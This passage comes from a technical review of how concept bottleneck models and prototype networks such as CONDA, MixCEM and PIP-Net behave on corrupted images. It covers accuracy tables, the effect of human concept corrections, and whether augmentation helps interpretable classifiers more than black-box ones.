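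The running time is modest. A batch of CIFAR-10-C images took 4.3 seconds, 4.1 of which were spent on the pseudo-labels. The stored statistics could be a bigger obstacle for fine-grained tasks. CUB, for example, has too few photographs per species to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 112 concepts without further assumptions.

### Adaptation brings a CBM close to its black-box teacher

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C using a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the fifteen corruptions at severity 2. The CBM in the last row learns its own concepts to maximise accuracy, so they have no names.

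| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | Corrupted | Adapted | CIFAR-100, clean | Corrupted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 91.2 | 66.7 | – | 62.7 | 51.9 | – |
| Linear, black box | 93.3 | 84.1 | – | 66.7 | 55.3 | – |
| Post-hoc CBM | 92.6 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 51.5 | 53.9 |
| Label-free CBM | 95.2 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| CBM with unnamed concepts | 96.3 | 89.8 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 70.8 |

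Before adaptation, both CBMs with named concepts lost more accuracy than the linear classifier and were less accurate on corrupted pictures. The label-free CBM did worse than the linear classifier on corrupted pictures even though it had done better on clean ones. In Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's test on birds, by contrast, it had a small advantage.

Adaptation brought these two CBMs to within 1.5 points of the linear classifier, which supplied many of the pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10-C, the gains are about as large as the reported standard errors. The CBM with unnamed concepts was already more accurate than the classifiers that supplied the pseudo-labels, and adaptation made it worse. CONDA therefore seems to work mostly by making the CBM imitate black-box classifiers. This provides a useful, readable explanation at roughly their accuracy, but the concepts don't add robustness.

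The linear classifier may also be a weak baseline. By the paper's formula, it could reproduce the class scores of every CBM in the table, yet on CIFAR-100 it was 17 points less accurate than the CBM with unnamed concepts. Either it was poorly trained or the formula leaves out part of that CBM. Better pseudo-labels do help the post-hoc CBM, which reached 90.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.3% on CIFAR-100-C with a method that also compares slightly altered copies of each picture.

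Choi and colleagues used severity 2 because severity 5 damaged the backbone's predictions too much to produce useful pseudo-labels. In a separate test, they adapted a post-hoc CBM to photographs of cats and dogs with new backgrounds and Gaussian noise at severity 5. Its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 67.6% after CONDA adjusted its concept vectors and last layer. The zero-shot classifier scored only 70.5%, so many of the pseudo-labels were probably wrong.

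In this test, the unadapted CBM was also 5.5 points more accurate than the linear classifier on the same backbone. Results in favour of a CBM are rare on ordinary photographs, but this test had only two categories, and the backgrounds changed along with the noise. Oddly, both classifiers scored higher with the noise than they did without it in the main results.

The paper's reported gain of up to 28% comes from images with changed backgrounds. On Waterbirds, adaptation raised the post-hoc concept bottleneck model from 32.0% to 60.7%, about the same as the zero-shot classifier's 61.1%.

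### Do the adapted concepts still mean what their names say?

CONDA moves the vector for a concept such as "grey wing" until the scores look normal for the pseudo-labelled category, but it never checks whether the concept is present in the picture. If fog hides a gull's beak, the adjustment can restore the usual score for "hooked beak", and the explanation will then list a beak that isn't visible. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the scores will move towards those of the wrong species. The penalty for moving far from the original vectors limits this drift, but it doesn't measure whether the vectors still represent the same concepts.

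Changes to the last layer are easier for a user to notice. After adaptation on Waterbirds, land-related concepts counted as evidence for "waterbird" because the test pictures showed waterbirds on land. Choi and colleagues consider this change in line with human intuition. But it replaces one misleading association with its opposite, and the classifier would fail again if the pictures went back to showing waterbirds on water.

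CONDA names each new concept by comparing the concept's scores across the test pictures with CLIP's scores for a list of candidate words, and it keeps a name only if the match is close enough. On Waterbirds, it named three of the five new concepts "feathers", "wings" and "beak", none of which were in the original list. In another test on the same dataset, accuracy was highest with five new concepts, but the match between concepts and names was best with four.

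A direct test for corrupted pictures would be to check whether the adapted vector still separates foggy photographs with grey wings from those without. Choi and colleagues do not report such a test. Until someone does, users should trust the names of adapted concepts less than those of the originals.

### Correcting concepts on noisy photographs

A person who corrects a concept supplies information that fog or noise may have removed from the classifier's features. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much this helps models with a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, after adding salt-and-pepper noise to up to 10% of each photograph's colour values. They divided the 112 concepts into 28 groups, such as all the wing colours, and corrected randomly chosen groups using the dataset's annotations.

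The table shows percent accuracy for a jointly trained CBM and a post-hoc CBM with a residual path, which lets features bypass the concepts.

| Groups corrected | CBM, clean | CBM, noisy | Residual, clean | Residual, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 14.4 | 71.8 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 9.8 |
| 40% | 90.4 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 95.4 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 28.6 |
| 80% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 86.3 | 40.6 |
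| All | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

With every concept corrected, noise no longer affects the plain CBM, so the 98.0% measures only how well a complete list of concepts identifies a species. The middle rows show more about how well a person and a classifier work together.

The residual path lets noise through even after every concept has been corrected. With all concepts corrected, the post-hoc CBM reached 83.8% on noisy photographs without the path, 33 points more than with it. On clean photographs, the path added about 5 points after the same correction. Someone who expects to correct concepts on noisy photographs is probably better off leaving the path out.

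MixCEM is the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built to limit leakage on corrupted pictures. Each concept has a fixed vector c̄ for "present" and another for "absent", and each of these receives a correction r(x) computed from the picture:

c(x) = c̄ + (1 − H(p))·r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) is its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0.97, the model keeps 81% of the picture's contribution, and at p = 0.6 it keeps only 3%. The method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, so a further step after training calibrates the probabilities. If fog makes the model confidently wrong about a concept, the model still uses the damaged information.

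On pictures shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to 20 points more accurate than concept embedding models after full correction. It also did better on blurred pictures. MixCEM took about 4% longer than a concept embedding model to make a prediction, and it has more settings to tune.

### How many corrections restore a label?

Suppose a CBM distinguishes herring gulls from common gulls by five equally weighted concepts. For a photograph of a herring gull, each concept adds 1 to the herring gull's lead if the model predicts it correctly and subtracts 1 if not. On a clear photograph, the lead is 5. If noise makes four of the concepts wrong, the lead falls to 1 − 4 = −3 and the model predicts "common gull". Correcting one wrong concept raises the lead to −1, and correcting a second raises it to 1, which restores the correct label even though two concepts are still wrong.

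Finding the right two is harder if a person picks concepts at random. Suppose the five concepts belong to five of CUB's 28 groups and the other groups don't help separate the two gulls. On average, the person would go through 2 × 29/5 = 11.6 groups, or 41% of them, to correct two misread concepts. The CBM in the experiment recovered most of its accuracy at a similar share. A program that asked first about the concepts separating the two leading species would need far fewer answers.

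Mistakes also increase the number of good corrections needed. If the person wrongly changes the one concept that the model had identified correctly, the lead drops to −5, and three good corrections are needed instead of two. The simulated expert in the experiment with noisy photographs, like Koh and colleagues', never made such mistakes. It also corrected concepts that the noise might have hidden from a person.

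A birdwatcher who can reliably fill in a dozen groups of features may also be able to name the bird. Correcting the model's features is more useful when a person can judge the features but not the label, or when the model needs only one or two of them checked. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of an expert helping a model with a noisy but readable X-ray.

### How PIP-Net learns stable prototypes

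Other remedies change the training. AR2 realigns heat maps, and Huang and colleagues add modules to part-prototype networks. PIP-Net builds stability into prototype learning from the start.

As *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) explains, PIP-Net applies a softmax to the prototype responses at each position in the picture. This turns them into shares that add up to 1 and pushes each patch towards a single prototype. The network then keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the picture, sₖ(x). *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) gives the score for class c as

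score_c(x) = Σₖ w_(c,k)·sₖ(x), with every w_(c,k) ≥ 0

so a prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it.

PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it learns the classes, using pairs of differently altered copies of the same picture. Baniecki and Biecek describe this as contrastive pretraining, and they list three parts of the training objective: a classification loss and two prototype losses. One of the prototype losses, called the alignment loss, compares the prototype shares at matching positions in the two copies. It is high if a gull's head belongs to prototype 12 in one copy and prototype 40 in the other, and lowest when the network assigns the head entirely to the same prototype in both. The network could achieve this trivially by assigning every patch in every picture to one prototype, so the other prototype loss pushes it to use many.

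If the copies differ in brightness and colour, this training directly penalises the model for matching them to different prototypes. This is consistent with PIP-Net's stability in Schlinge and colleagues' test.

The softmax can also make a match fail abruptly. The version in *MedicalPatchNet* has 768 prototypes. If one prototype has a raw response of 12 at some position and all the others have 0, its share is 99.5%. If fog reduces the response to 9, the share falls to 91%, and at 6 it falls to 34%. A user might see nearly constant explanations as the fog thickens, and then the match would suddenly disappear.

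A prototype that responds the same way to two copies of a picture is also not necessarily understandable. *Personalized Interpretability* notes that users often find PIP-Net's parts conceptually unclear. For example, a prototype could respond consistently to a mixture of beaks and twigs and still satisfy the alignment loss.

### Does augmentation help interpretable classifiers more?

Black-box networks can also use consistency training, and AugMix applies a similar method to their predictions. Training both kinds of classifier with and without the same augmentation, then comparing the gains, would show whether the readable step adds anything. If a black-box network's accuracy on corrupted images rises from 60% to 68% and a matched CBM's rises from 58% to 66%, augmentation is useful but its benefit doesn't depend on interpretability. If the CBM's accuracy rises to 70% instead, its gain is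 4 points larger than the black-box network's, and that difference needs an explanation.

No published study appears to have compared how much interpretable and standard classifiers gain from training on corrupted images. The nearest evidence is on adversarial perturbations. Rasheed and colleagues found that training on attacked images helped the standard network more, enough for it to overtake the interpretable one on CUB. Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet much less sensitive to JPEG compression by training it on randomly compressed images, but they had no black-box network for comparison. Assuming equal gains is therefore a reasonable default, but the support for it is weak.

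One reason to expect a difference is that augmentation can make the concept annotations wrong, even though it normally leaves the label unchanged. A strong shift in hue may turn a gull's grey wing blue while leaving the gull recognisable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained their CBMs on randomly cropped photographs, and a crop can remove the beak from an image still annotated "hooked beak". Such training encourages the CBM to predict the beak's shape from the rest of the bird, which Raman and colleagues consider a defect.

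Noise and mild blur are safer alterations because they rarely change which concepts apply. For stronger alterations, a training program could keep the species label but drop the annotations of any concept that the alteration hides or changes. This would require the location of each bird part, which CUB annotates but most datasets do not.

A post-hoc CBM has a frozen backbone, so augmentation can change only its concept vectors and last layer. One could add foggy copies of the example pictures that define "grey wing", then choose the concept vector that best separates pictures with grey wings from those without, in both clear and foggy conditions. Unlike CONDA's adjustment, this would use pictures that someone had already labelled as showing the concept or not.
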